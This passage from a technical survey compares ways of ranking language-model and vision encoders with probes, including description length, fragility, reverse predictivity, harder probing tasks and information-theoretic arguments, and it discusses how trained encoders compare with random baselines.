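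Better evidence for description length comes from repeated runs. Voita and Titov trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo's layers with five random seeds, using the Penn Treebank. The first layer was more accurate with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), and the second layer was more accurate with another (97.48% against 97.38%). The code lengths differed clearly with every seed, and in the main experiment they were 96 kilobits for the first layer and 115 for the second. The seeds changed only the probe, so these runs don't capture the variation from retraining ELMo or sampling new text.

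Code length was also more consistent than accuracy when they changed the probe. With only the word vectors as input, probes in eight of ten settings were more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was longer in all ten. A probe can learn random tags, but it needs many examples because it has to learn each word's tag separately.

Voita and Titov also tried a code in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, using more bits for weights that need more precision. Its results mostly matched those of the online code. One exception is coreference with ELMo's second layer, where the code with explicit weights is longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 kilobits against 54.3), but the online code is shorter for the trained network (55 against 65).

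Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise a more basic problem, which is that the ranking can depend on the size of the dataset. They measured the description length of part-of-speech tags in nats, units of about 1.44 bits:

| Representation | 461 examples | 474,838 examples |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors | 885 | 92,403 |
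| ELMo, first layer | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| ELMo, second layer | 1,018 | 65,469 |

With 461 examples the plain word vectors have the shortest code, and with 474,838 they have by far the longest. The ranking also changed with the number of examples for handwritten digits. A representation learned from the digits themselves came first with 60 examples, and one learned from ordinary photographs came first with about 32,000.

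They construct an extreme case to show why this happens. The input is a string of d bits, and the label is whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with some fixed probability, such as 10 percent. Another is the raw string. The noisy copy gives 90 percent accuracy from the start and never improves. The raw string is nearly useless until the probe has seen about d suitable examples, after which the probe can solve a system of equations for the positions and make no further mistakes. A linear probe could not do this, so the example assumes a more capable learner. The noisy copy therefore ranks higher on a small dataset and the raw string ranks higher on a large one, and both rankings are correct.

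Whitney and colleagues therefore ask the researcher to say in advance what loss ε would count as solving the task. The *ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of training examples with which the probe's expected loss is at most ε. *Surplus description length* adds up only the part of the loss above ε:

Σ max(0, L(i) − ε),

where L(i) is the expected loss after i training examples and the sum continues over an unlimited supply of them. With ε at 0.1 nats, ELMo's first layer needed 237,967 examples and its second layer 474,838, although their final losses were 0.08 and 0.09. The word vectors had not reached the target with all the data. The factor of two between the layers may be partly an artefact of the dataset sizes at which the probes were trained, since one size is almost exactly double the other. With only 461 examples, both measures give nothing except a lower bound for each representation,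 which is the right answer when there is too little data to tell.

The result now depends on the target ε instead of the dataset size. In the invented example, a target of 0.3 bits per label would require 200 examples with encoder A and 800 with encoder B, while a target of 0.1 would require 800 with both. Whitney and colleagues argue that practitioners often know what performance is good enough, and that an explicit target is in any case better than one implied by the available dataset. The result still depends on the type of probe and how the researcher trains it.

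Description length rewards anything that helps a probe learn from few labels, including word identity. Labels cost money, so of the measures in this section it comes closest to what a user of an encoder would want. This is also why it ranks ELMo's first layer above the second, while selectivity ranks them the other way round. For the same reason, it doesn't measure what training taught the encoder. On Voita and Titov's tagging task, the description length is 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with random layers on top of them, which mix in the neighbouring words, and 192 with trained layers. Untrained layers therefore achieve 168 of the 270 kilobits saved.

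### Fragility

A probe can also be accurate on clean vectors but fail when a little noise is added to them. In June 2026, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposed measuring how much noise makes a probe fail. The method trains a linear probe, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the test vectors, and raises σ in steps until accuracy falls below 60 percent (guessing would score 50). The value of σ at that point is the *critical noise*, and a representation with a low critical noise is fragile.

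For a linear probe, critical noise is closely related to the margin. Noise moves an example towards or away from the hyperplane by a random amount with standard deviation σ. An example on the correct side at distance m stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every test example were at the same distance m, accuracy would fall to 60 percent when Φ(m/σ) = 0.6, so σ would be about 4m. Doubling the distance would double the critical noise, even if accuracy without noise was already 100 percent.

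The paper's probes for morally loaded sentences had levelled off by step 4,000 of OLMo-2 1B's training, but the mean critical noise kept changing:

| Training step | Accuracy | Critical noise | Critical noise after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94.2 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| 36,000 | 95.3 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

The last column shows that the apparent increase in fragility in the third column, about fourfold while accuracy stayed flat, is mostly an effect of the size of the vectors. Shrinking all the vectors tenfold shrinks the critical noise tenfold, without changing what a probe can predict from them. Rescaling every layer at every checkpoint so that the entries have a root mean square of 1 removes this effect and nearly all of the trend.

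The same correction removes most of a large difference between layers. The entries of the vectors are about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. At step 36,000, the late layers tolerated seven times as much noise as the early layers before rescaling, but only about twice as much after it. The remaining difference may not reflect robustness either, because noise that is equal in all directions affects two layers differently if their vectors spread out in different ways. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports all of this and recommends rescaled noise for any comparison between layers. On this dataset, the corrected measure showed little change that accuracy had not already shown.

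One result holds after the correction. The paper fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Probe accuracy afterwards was 74 percent for the fables and 75 percent for the other two. The model trained on repeated statements had the lowest critical noise, but its vectors were also about 10 percent smaller. A new analysis rescaled the vectors and calculated critical noise from the distances to the hyperplane instead of in steps. The model trained on repeated statements still had the lowest value, at 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the two trained on natural text.

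Rescaling removed about two thirds of the gap. The remaining difference between the fables and the repeated statements was 0.44, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The interval barely excludes zero, and it does not include variation between runs because each text had only one fine-tuning run. The experiment is an example of encoders that tie at a middling accuracy, far from the ceiling, but differ in robustness. It would be worth repeating with more seeds.

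Different encoders are also hard to compare because rescaling does not correct for width. Suppose we copy every entry of a vector, so that 768 entries become 1,536. The copies contain no new information, and the root mean square stays the same. But the probe can now average two copies of each entry with independent noise, which raises its critical noise by a factor of √2, or 41 percent. This redundancy is useful to someone who expects noisy vectors, for instance because they store them at low precision, but the higher critical noise is misleading as evidence that a wider encoder represents the label better.

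We can also learn little from the experiments about random features. At step 0, before any training, mean accuracy was 58.6 percent, already below the 60 percent threshold, so most layers automatically received the lowest possible critical noise. Testing whether fragility can rank encoders on a saturated task would require a task on which untrained networks score well, with those networks' critical noise as a baseline.

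### Reverse predictivity

An ordinary probe predicts the label from the vector. *Reverse predictivity* runs the regression the other way and asks how much of the vector the labels can predict. Kutluozen and colleagues, who published their study in October 2026, apply it to numerical labels such as the positions of objects in an image. They call these labels factors. Forward R² is the share of the factors' variance that a linear probe predicts from the vectors. Reverse R² is the share of the vectors' variance that a linear function of the factors predicts:

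reverse R² = 1 − E‖f(x) − W z(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f‖²,

where f(x) is the vector, z(x) holds the factors, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants.

Forward and reverse R² can be very different. Suppose a vector has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and two of them are the horizontal and vertical position of an object. A probe can recover the position perfectly, so forward R² is 1. The position accounts for only two of the 100 entries, so reverse R² is 0.02. In general, if the vector is a linear function of the factors plus an uncorrelated remainder, reverse R² is the variance of the linear part divided by the total variance.

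Even an ideal encoder may be unable to reach 1. A linear function of r independent factors varies in at most r directions, so it cannot account for more variance than the r directions in which the vectors vary most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the vectors' principal components, in descending order, then

reverse R² ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ)/(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d),

where d is the width of the encoder. Dividing by this ceiling makes encoders with different distributions of variance easier to compare.

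Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the measure in a simulation with two factors, the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small ReLU network. When the ReLU network had random weights, forward R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100, so their theoretical result about very wide random networks applies at moderate width here. Reverse R² levelled off near 0.2. The random network had bent the square into a curved surface, and the probe used little of the resulting variation.

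The trained networks also differed from each other. At a width of 1,024, both had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the one trained without it. The penalty probably makes the difference because a readout needs large weights to pick up a factor stored in a direction with little variance. A readout can therefore recover the factors equally well from two encoders that differ in how prominently they store them.

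The main experiment compared DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels, to copies of the same network with random weights. Both were given computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, and the probes had to recover the twelve coordinates of the figures' positions.

| Measure | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
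| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Tuning the probe's penalty on large weights doubled the random network's forward score and hardly changed DINOv3's. The random network's vectors had far less variance, so the fixed penalty had restrained its probe much more. Using only the fixed penalty would have overestimated what training contributed. Even after tuning, the task is not saturated. The random network fell short mainly on the animals, which are small. Reverse R² differed between the two networks by a factor of about nine and hardly depended on the penalty. For one of the two drawing styles, DINOv3 reached 35 percent of its ceiling and the random network reached 5 percent.

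Two related tests support the same conclusion. DINOv3's top 17 principal components captured 90 percent of the variance that the factors could predict, while the random networks needed 55 to 59 components. A probe trained on scenes in one style also worked better on the other style when it used DINOv3's vectors than when it used the random network's. Across styles, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.65 for DINOv3 and 0.23 for the random network, compared with 0.91 and 0.51 within one style. This second test did not separate CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, from its random copy, as their correlations across styles were 0.34 and 0.31.

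All six vision transformers in the study had a higher reverse R² than their random copies on these scenes, as did the two tested on photographs of faces. On 3D Shapes, a set of simple computer-drawn images of a single object, DINOv3 had a lower reverse R² than its random copies, 0.11 compared with 0.67. Both had a forward R² of 0.96 there, so the task is saturated and an additional measure should be most useful on tasks of this kind.

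The random networks' higher reverse R² is weak evidence that they have the better representation. In such simple images, the factors account for much of the variation in the pixels themselves, and the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. A random network that stays close to its input therefore also gets a high reverse R². DINOv3 spreads its variance over more directions, presumably because it also represents things that matter in ordinary photographs but not in these images. The result also depends on how the researcher encodes the factors. The random networks are 0.56 ahead if the researcher encodes angles by their sine and cosine and leaves out categories such as shape, but DINOv3 is 0.08 ahead if the researcher numbers the values of every factor in order. Kutluozen and colleagues say that reverse predictivity is not a score of encoder quality.

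The three sizes of DINOv3 show the same pattern without any random networks. From the smallest to the largest, forward R² on the drawn scenes rises from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² falls from 0.26 to 0.17. The people and animals can be located most accurately from the largest model's vectors, but they account for the smallest share of the variance in those vectors. A low reverse R² for one set of factors is not a defect in an encoder meant for many tasks, because such an encoder should represent many other things too. But it does mean that decoding a factor from the largest model is not enough to show that the factor is one of the main things its vectors represent.

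## Third view: use harder probing tasks

When a word's identity almost determines its label, any encoder that keeps different words apart will score well, trained or not. Researchers who take the third view see this as a fault in the task. Normalised gain and extra measures such as fragility don't create more room to improve on a random encoder, so these researchers look for labels that a probe cannot predict from each word alone.

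Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, tested a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag. It tagged 83 to 87 percent of words correctly in Basque, English, Finnish and Turkish, and 72 percent in Marathi. They also tried *dependency arc labelling*, in which the probe is given a word and the word it grammatically depends on, and names their relation, such as subject or object. A similar table of word pairs was right 58 to 68 percent of the time. They call both tasks "toyish" and recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find which word each word in a sentence depends on.

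### Accuracy against complexity

To compare encoders, they train many probes on each one and plot every probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a frontier, and the area under it is the *Pareto hypervolume*. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and an encoder has two optimal probes, one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, and the other with complexity 0.5 and accuracy 0.9. The hypervolume is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.69. An encoder gets a high score if even simple probes are accurate on it.

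One measure of a linear probe's complexity is the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent weighted sums the probe computes. Another is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which reflects the size of the weights. For probes with hidden layers, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by retraining the probe on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on that training set shows how much it can memorise.

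When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, the simplest probes did best on one-hot vectors, which identify a word with a 1 in its own entry and a 0 in the entry for every other word in the vocabulary, and contain no other information. On tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either one-hot vectors or fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, beat BERT at every level of complexity. In English, one-hot vectors did best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a variant of BERT, did best with complex ones. Results were similar when complexity was measured by rank.

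A rank-2 probe shows why one-hot vectors do so well. It reduces each vector to a point on a plane and picks the tag whose direction matches best. With one-hot vectors, training can place each word anywhere on that plane, including exactly in the direction of its usual tag, so rank 2 is enough to store the whole lookup table, however many tags there are. With BERT, the point's two coordinates are weighted sums of the vector's 768 entries, and the weights are the same for every word. For a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the one-hot probe has 40,000 weights for placing words and the BERT probe has 1,536, but they are equally simple when measured by rank. The one-hot result is therefore partly due to how the study measures complexity.

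Pimentel and colleagues also gave each word a fixed random vector. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so they identify words almost as well as one-hot vectors do. The paper reports that these vectors too almost always beat BERT with simple probes, but not over the whole range of probe complexity. On English tagging, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, their hypervolume was 0.63, against 0.91 for BERT.

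Measuring complexity by memorisation removes the advantage of one-hot vectors. The hypervolumes for English are then:

| Representation | Tagging | Arc labelling | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word vectors | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| One-hot | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| fastText | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ALBERT | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

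BERT's lead over fastText grows from 0.04 on tagging to 0.17 on parsing. It also grows in Basque (from 0.01 to 0.10), Finnish (from 0 to 0.13) and Turkish (from −0.02 to 0.04). In Marathi, BERT trails fastText on both tasks.

Parsing clearly separates encoders that use context from those that do not. It does much less to rank the encoders that use context, since BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are within 0.03 of each other on parsing and within 0.02 on tagging. The comparison also lacks an untrained transformer. Even random layers mix in information from neighbouring words, so some of BERT's lead over fastText may come from its architecture rather than its training.

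### Removing items that a probe can memorise

Another way to make a task harder is to keep the labels and remove the easy test items. In *edge probing*, a probe labels a word or phrase, or a pair of them, from their vectors alone. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge-probing datasets covering ten tasks. They counted a test item as memorisable if it also occurs in the training data and has only one label there. The share of memorisable test items ranged from 3 to 98 percent. They then removed these items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies whose weights, including the word vectors, were random.

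On 11 of the 17 datasets, the random copies lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained models did, and on 8 of those 11 the share was more than twice as large. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on BERT and its random copy for five of the datasets. The accuracies before filtering are calculated from the filtered accuracies and relative losses that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

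| Task | Items removed | BERT, before | Random, before | BERT, after | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 96.8 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Type of named entity (CoNLL-2003) | 87% | 96.8 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 54.3 |
| Type of dependency (Penn Treebank) | 62% | 86.6 | 52.6 | 78.6 | 33.6 |
| Whether two words are linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 68.9 | 66.3 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
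| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 56.2 | 22.6 | 55.1 | 22.4 |

The gap on parts of speech was already 31 points before filtering, which nearly doubled it. These random copies lacked the trained word vectors that had helped Hewitt and Liang's untrained network. On relations between nouns, where a probe could memorise almost nothing, the gap was 34 points without filtering. Both results fit the idea that random encoders do well when a probe can rely on word identity.

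Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length may be unnecessary on large datasets, since ordinary accuracy separates trained from random encoders once the memorisable items are removed. But the filter may produce part of that separation. It leaves only words that are ambiguous in the training data or absent from it. A random copy of BERT gives an unseen word a vector with little information about which known words it resembles, so a probe has almost no basis for predicting its label. Trained word vectors place the word near similar ones, even without context. The wider gap may therefore largely reflect the training of the word vectors. A baseline with trained word vectors and random layers could test this.

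Most of the items left after filtering are probably words that do not occur in the training data. The filter removed 90 percent of the tagging items in the English Web Treebank, but Pimentel and colleagues' lookup table labeled only 86 percent of words in the same treebank correctly. If every removed word had appeared in training with only its correct label, the lookup table would have scored at least 90 percent. The filter therefore seems to have removed most words that occur in the training data, ambiguous or not.

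A filter based on an encoder's own answers would be worse. Suppose two encoders are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 items and their errors are independent. Removing every item that the first encoder gets right leaves 200 items. The first encoder scores 0 percent on them and the second still scores 80 percent, although the two are equally good. Random networks used as the filter would also score artificially low if the researcher reused them as the baseline instead of drawing new ones.

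*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a related problem with fine-tuned language models. It used AFLite, an algorithm that discards items that are easy for a chosen model. The ranking of the tested models depended on which model was used as the filter. Stronger filters leave more items on which every model performs close to chance, which makes rankings noisier. The filtered set can also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

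### Designing a task with a low lexical floor

Researchers can also write new test items that contain few lexical cues. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* does this for moral judgements. Its original pairs differ only in one morally loaded word. Its new *compositional* pairs keep the action the same and change its moral meaning with one or two milder words. For example, the pairs contrast lying to protect a brother with lying to humiliate him, and giving bread to a hungry stranger with giving it to a wealthy one.

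The dataset has 200 pairs, 50 for each of four constructions: the motive of an action, its target, its consequence, and the roles of the people involved. Every pair had to pass five checks:

- The two sentences differ in length by at most two words.
- Each has 8 to 20 words.
- They share at least 60 percent of their content words.
- Neither contains any of 47 strongly loaded words, such as "murder".
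- No sentence appears twice.

A lexical floor is fair only if both sentences of a pair are on the same side of the train/test split, because otherwise the words they share would leak across it. The table compares the floors for four tasks with the accuracy of linear probes on OLMo-2 1B after 36,000 training steps, averaged over its layers.

| Task | Lexical floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 0.86 | 0.96 |
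| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral pairs | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The compositional pairs leave far more room above the floor than the original moral pairs, but the probe's lead over the floor is only slightly larger (0.14 versus 0.10). A stricter test trains the probe on three constructions and tests it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the contrasting words. On the fully trained model, the probe averaged 0.848 on the unseen construction, compared with 0.598 for a bag-of-words classifier. On the construction about roles, which has the lowest lexical floor (0.57), the probe still reached 0.81. At initialisation, transfer was at chance, so random features do not solve this task.

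*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* concludes that the model works out moral meaning from context. The comparison with a bag of words does not quite establish this. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are more positive words than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", even in isolation. A bag-of-words classifier treats "safe" and "innocent" as unrelated, while trained word vectors are likely to capture their similar tone. A probe could therefore transfer between many of the pairs by detecting positive words, without combining the meanings of words. It would fail on pairs like the hungry and the wealthy stranger, where the less positive word belongs to the moral sentence. A probe on the average of the model's trained word vectors would be a better baseline here than a bag of words or an untrained network.

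Accuracy on the harder task also levels off. Transfer accuracy rose to about 0.82 by step 9,000 and was only 0.83 at step 36,000, so it distinguishes early checkpoints from each other but not later ones. The ordinary test split has only 40 pairs, or 80 sentences. At an accuracy of 0.77, the standard error is almost 5 points, too large to rank encoders that differ by two or three points.

### Floors and harder splits in recent studies

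Splitting existing data differently can leave more room for improvement over the baseline without new labels. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated floors for four well-known probing studies of language models, mostly with classifiers that see only short runs of letters or words. In one study, probes had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's vectors with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. The text classifier reached 92 to 98 percent on the same conversations. Language models had played the users in these conversations, and their text revealed the attributes.

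Another study had probed whether statements are true. For statements that compare two numbers, the text classifier alone was 97 to 99 percent accurate. When Garg trained the classifier on these comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49 percent. The published probes scored 97 percent on the same transfer. The property and the type of probe stayed the same, but the margin by which a probe could outperform the text classifier grew from at most 3 points to about 50.

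How a label is defined can matter as much as the split. A third study probed a network trained on the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs. A baseline classifier that uses only who placed each disc, and ignores flips, labels squares as black, white or empty with 80 percent accuracy. A linear probe on the network scored 74 percent. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the baseline scored 81 percent and a linear probe scored 99 percent.

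Several other recent studies prevent a probe from relying on familiar words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probes how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word from the probe's training set appears in its test set. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) probes who is supposed to carry out an action in sentences with verbs like "promised", and holds out one verb at a time. It also explains that such a control can fail if a researcher first selects sentences of a single type, because they all have the same label and any probe scores 100 percent, even on the input layer. *Test Harder than You Train* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2021) makes the test items harder than the training items, so a probe has to extrapolate.

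*Structured but Silent* (2026) probes which capabilities a user's request calls for, and includes 220 requests with misleading surface cues. On these requests, probes of Llama 3.1 8B predicted the targeted label with 79 percent accuracy, compared with about 62 percent for two text-based baselines. One baseline was a trained sentence encoder, which is harder to beat than a list of words.

Reporting the baseline score is useful even when it is high. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed a language model for ten emotions and reached 63.6 percent at layer 11. Guessing would score 10 percent, but a word-based classifier scored 54.6 and a probe on the model's input word vectors scored 54.5. The deeper layers therefore account for about 9 points of the result. *TRL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for encoders of data tables, includes a word-based baseline and random vectors of the same width as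 each encoder's. An encoder that only matches the random vectors gets no credit, because its score must come from the probe.

### Stronger probes and lower ceilings

A harder task may need a stronger probe, which can solve more of the task on its own. Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested whether probes could tell if two words are linked. After filtering, linear probes scored 64.5 percent on BERT and 63.1 percent on its random copy, while probes with one hidden layer scored 86.7 and 80.1 percent. The stronger probe widened the gap from about 1 point to 7 but also raised the random copy's score by 17 points.

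Pimentel and colleagues' parsing probe is not linear either. It passes each word's vector through two small networks and combines the results for each pair of words with another weight matrix. In English, random word vectors scored within 0.01 of fastText with this probe, so its performance without context depended very little on trained word vectors. One-hot vectors still scored highest on parsing with the simplest probes, so restricting the probe does not solve the problem.

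Parsing probes can also rely on word meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two kinds of parsing probe on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with the grammar unchanged but invented words in place of many real ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". With one probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still led a baseline of word vectors and positions by 20.4 points.

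The other probe, which predicts how many links separate two words, gave less favourable results. BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words shrank by 53 percent and RoBERTa's by 77 percent. GPT-2 scored slightly below a rule that links each word to its neighbour. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell caution that the probes may have caused these results, since they had never seen invented words in training, and draw no conclusion about how much grammar the models represent.

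A low score on a hard task can be ambiguous in the same way. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports that its probes levelled off at 0.77 on both compositional pairs and grammatical errors. The model may not represent these properties any better, or a linear probe may not be able to extract more from vectors averaged over the whole sentence, since averaging discards much of the word order. The paper proposes repeating the experiment on larger models. If accuracy on the compositional pairs rises with model size while accuracy on grammatical errors does not, that would suggest that the model was the limiting factor.

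The data can also limit how well a probe can score. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the highest possible probe score can be calculated. When the individual studies became noisier, the share of variance that a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered about four fifths of the gap between floor and ceiling in both cases, so the vectors had not become less informative relative to what the data allowed. Making a task harder by making its inputs less informative therefore lowers the ceiling and leaves less room for encoders to differ.

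## Fourth view: probe accuracy is the wrong quantity for ranking

Researchers who take the fourth view think that probe accuracy measures the wrong thing, so fixing the baseline, the measure or the task, as supporters of the first three views suggest, would not be enough for probes to rank encoders. The main arguments for this view come from three papers published in 2020.

### No encoder adds information to a sentence

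Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a label T, and H(T | S) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the sentence S. The *mutual information*, I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S), is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that knowing the sentence removes.

An encoder f computes its vectors f(S) from the sentence alone. By the *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem, such a computation can lose information about the label but cannot add any:

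I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Now suppose that the encoder never gives two sentences the same vectors. Some function g then recovers the sentence from its vectors, so g(f(S)) = S. Computing g cannot add information either, so

I(T; S) = I(T; g(f(S))) ≤ I(T; f(S)).

The two inequalities together give I(T; f(S)) = I(T; S). If BERT keeps all sentences distinct, its vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentences do. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* presents this proof and calls searching the vectors for syntax "nonsensical" if the aim is to measure mutual information, because researchers already know the answer.

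The proof does not depend on training. A random encoder that maps each sentence to a different representation keeps all the information in the sentences, and no trained encoder can keep more. By this measure, the random-feature baseline already has the maximum score on every task, so a trained encoder cannot beat it even on a harder task.

The paper only assumed that no two vectors coincide. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is an analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two vectors differ.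 If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the vectors therefore differ with probability 1, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in several trained models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. From the vectors in one layer of GPT-2 Small, their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. It tries candidate tokens one position at a time and runs the model on each, which is far more than a linear probe can do. They conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, the information is still present.

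Some encoders do lose information. Averaging fixed word vectors, for example, discards word order. But among encoders that lose nothing, any gap between probes must reflect how hard the information is to extract. In the experiments in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, the uncertainty about an English word's tag is 3.61 bits. Deep probes left 0.64 bits of it with one-hot vectors and 0.39 with fastText vectors, although both kinds identify the word and so contain essentially the same information. This 0.25-bit gap is larger than BERT's 0.16-bit lead over fastText. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText, even though a BERT vector also identifies its word and so cannot contain less information about the tag. The paper attributes such results to finite training data.

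This argument does not affect one use of probes, which is to measure how much the rest of a sentence matters for tagging a word. With perfect probes, this would be the difference between the information about the tag in the word's vector and in the word alone. It would be a fact about language, and the same for every encoder that loses no information.

### Information that a limited probe can use

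An encoder could also assign a different whole number to every sentence. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out that these numbers would have the same mutual information with any label as BERT's vectors, though BERT's vectors are obviously more useful. They accept the proof but conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

Their alternative comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, who measure what a limited predictor can extract. Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can reach when it predicts the label T from the vector R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without the vector. The *usable information* is

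I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For a more limited V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and a computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text, though a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message makes the information usable. An encoder can likewise turn a sentence into vectors from which a linear probe can predict the label.

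The price is that rankings now depend on V. Suppose that the label is the XOR of two random bits. Encoder A outputs the two bits, and encoder B outputs a copy of the label that is wrong 10 percent of the time. With unlimited training data, the usable information in bits is:

| Encoder output | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| A: the two bits | 0 | 1 |
| B: the noisy copy | 0.53 | 0.53 |

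The best linear probe on A's output does no better than chance, so B ranks first. A probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so A then ranks first, and both rankings are correct. Encoder A illustrates the general point in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) that vectors that store a label in a highly nonlinear form can have high mutual information with it but offer little usable information.

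Real encoders can change places in the same way, as ELMo's second layer and the untrained network did in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment.

Usable information does not favour training either, because random layers can create it. If encoder A also passed its two bits through a suitable random ReLU unit, a linear probe could separate the classes, and the encoder's usable information would rise from 0 to 1 bit. Saturated tasks exist because random layers can have this effect.

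Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores the property, and deliberately do not name a correct one. They also change how a layer is compared with a baseline, because subtracting the score of plain word vectors penalises the layer for losing information those vectors already supply. A layer that encoded only the tags of ambiguous words would score below the word vectors, because few words are ambiguous. In *conditional probing*, one probe gets the word vector together with the layer's vector, and another gets the word vector padded with zeros. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the layer adds.

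For part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, ordinary subtraction gives the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. So half of the first layer's lead under subtraction came from retaining more of the word vectors' information. In RoBERTa, ordinary subtraction suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the part not available from the word vectors persists much deeper into the network.

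Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the 2020 proof, revised their position in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They consider it arbitrary to allow only linear probes, and limit the training data instead. They measure how many bits a probe gains from the vectors after seeing N labelled examples. The gain is zero with no examples and can become negative as examples are added. With unlimited data, it approaches the mutual information if the probe can represent the true relationship between vectors and labels, and the usable information otherwise. When labelled examples of English grammatical relations were scarce, probes overfitted to the vectors from BERT and similar models and predicted worse than if they had ignored the vectors, while FastText vectors still improved predictions.

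The curves also support the original proof. In English tagging, random word vectors started far behind fastText and slowly approached it as the training data grew. Pimentel and Cotterell conclude that researchers need harder tasks only if their measure is too crude, since tagging is already hard with few examples. This contradicts *Pareto Probing*, which they had co-written. Because results change with the amount of training data, the order of two encoders can depend on N as well as on V.

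### Probes can read neighbouring words from a vector

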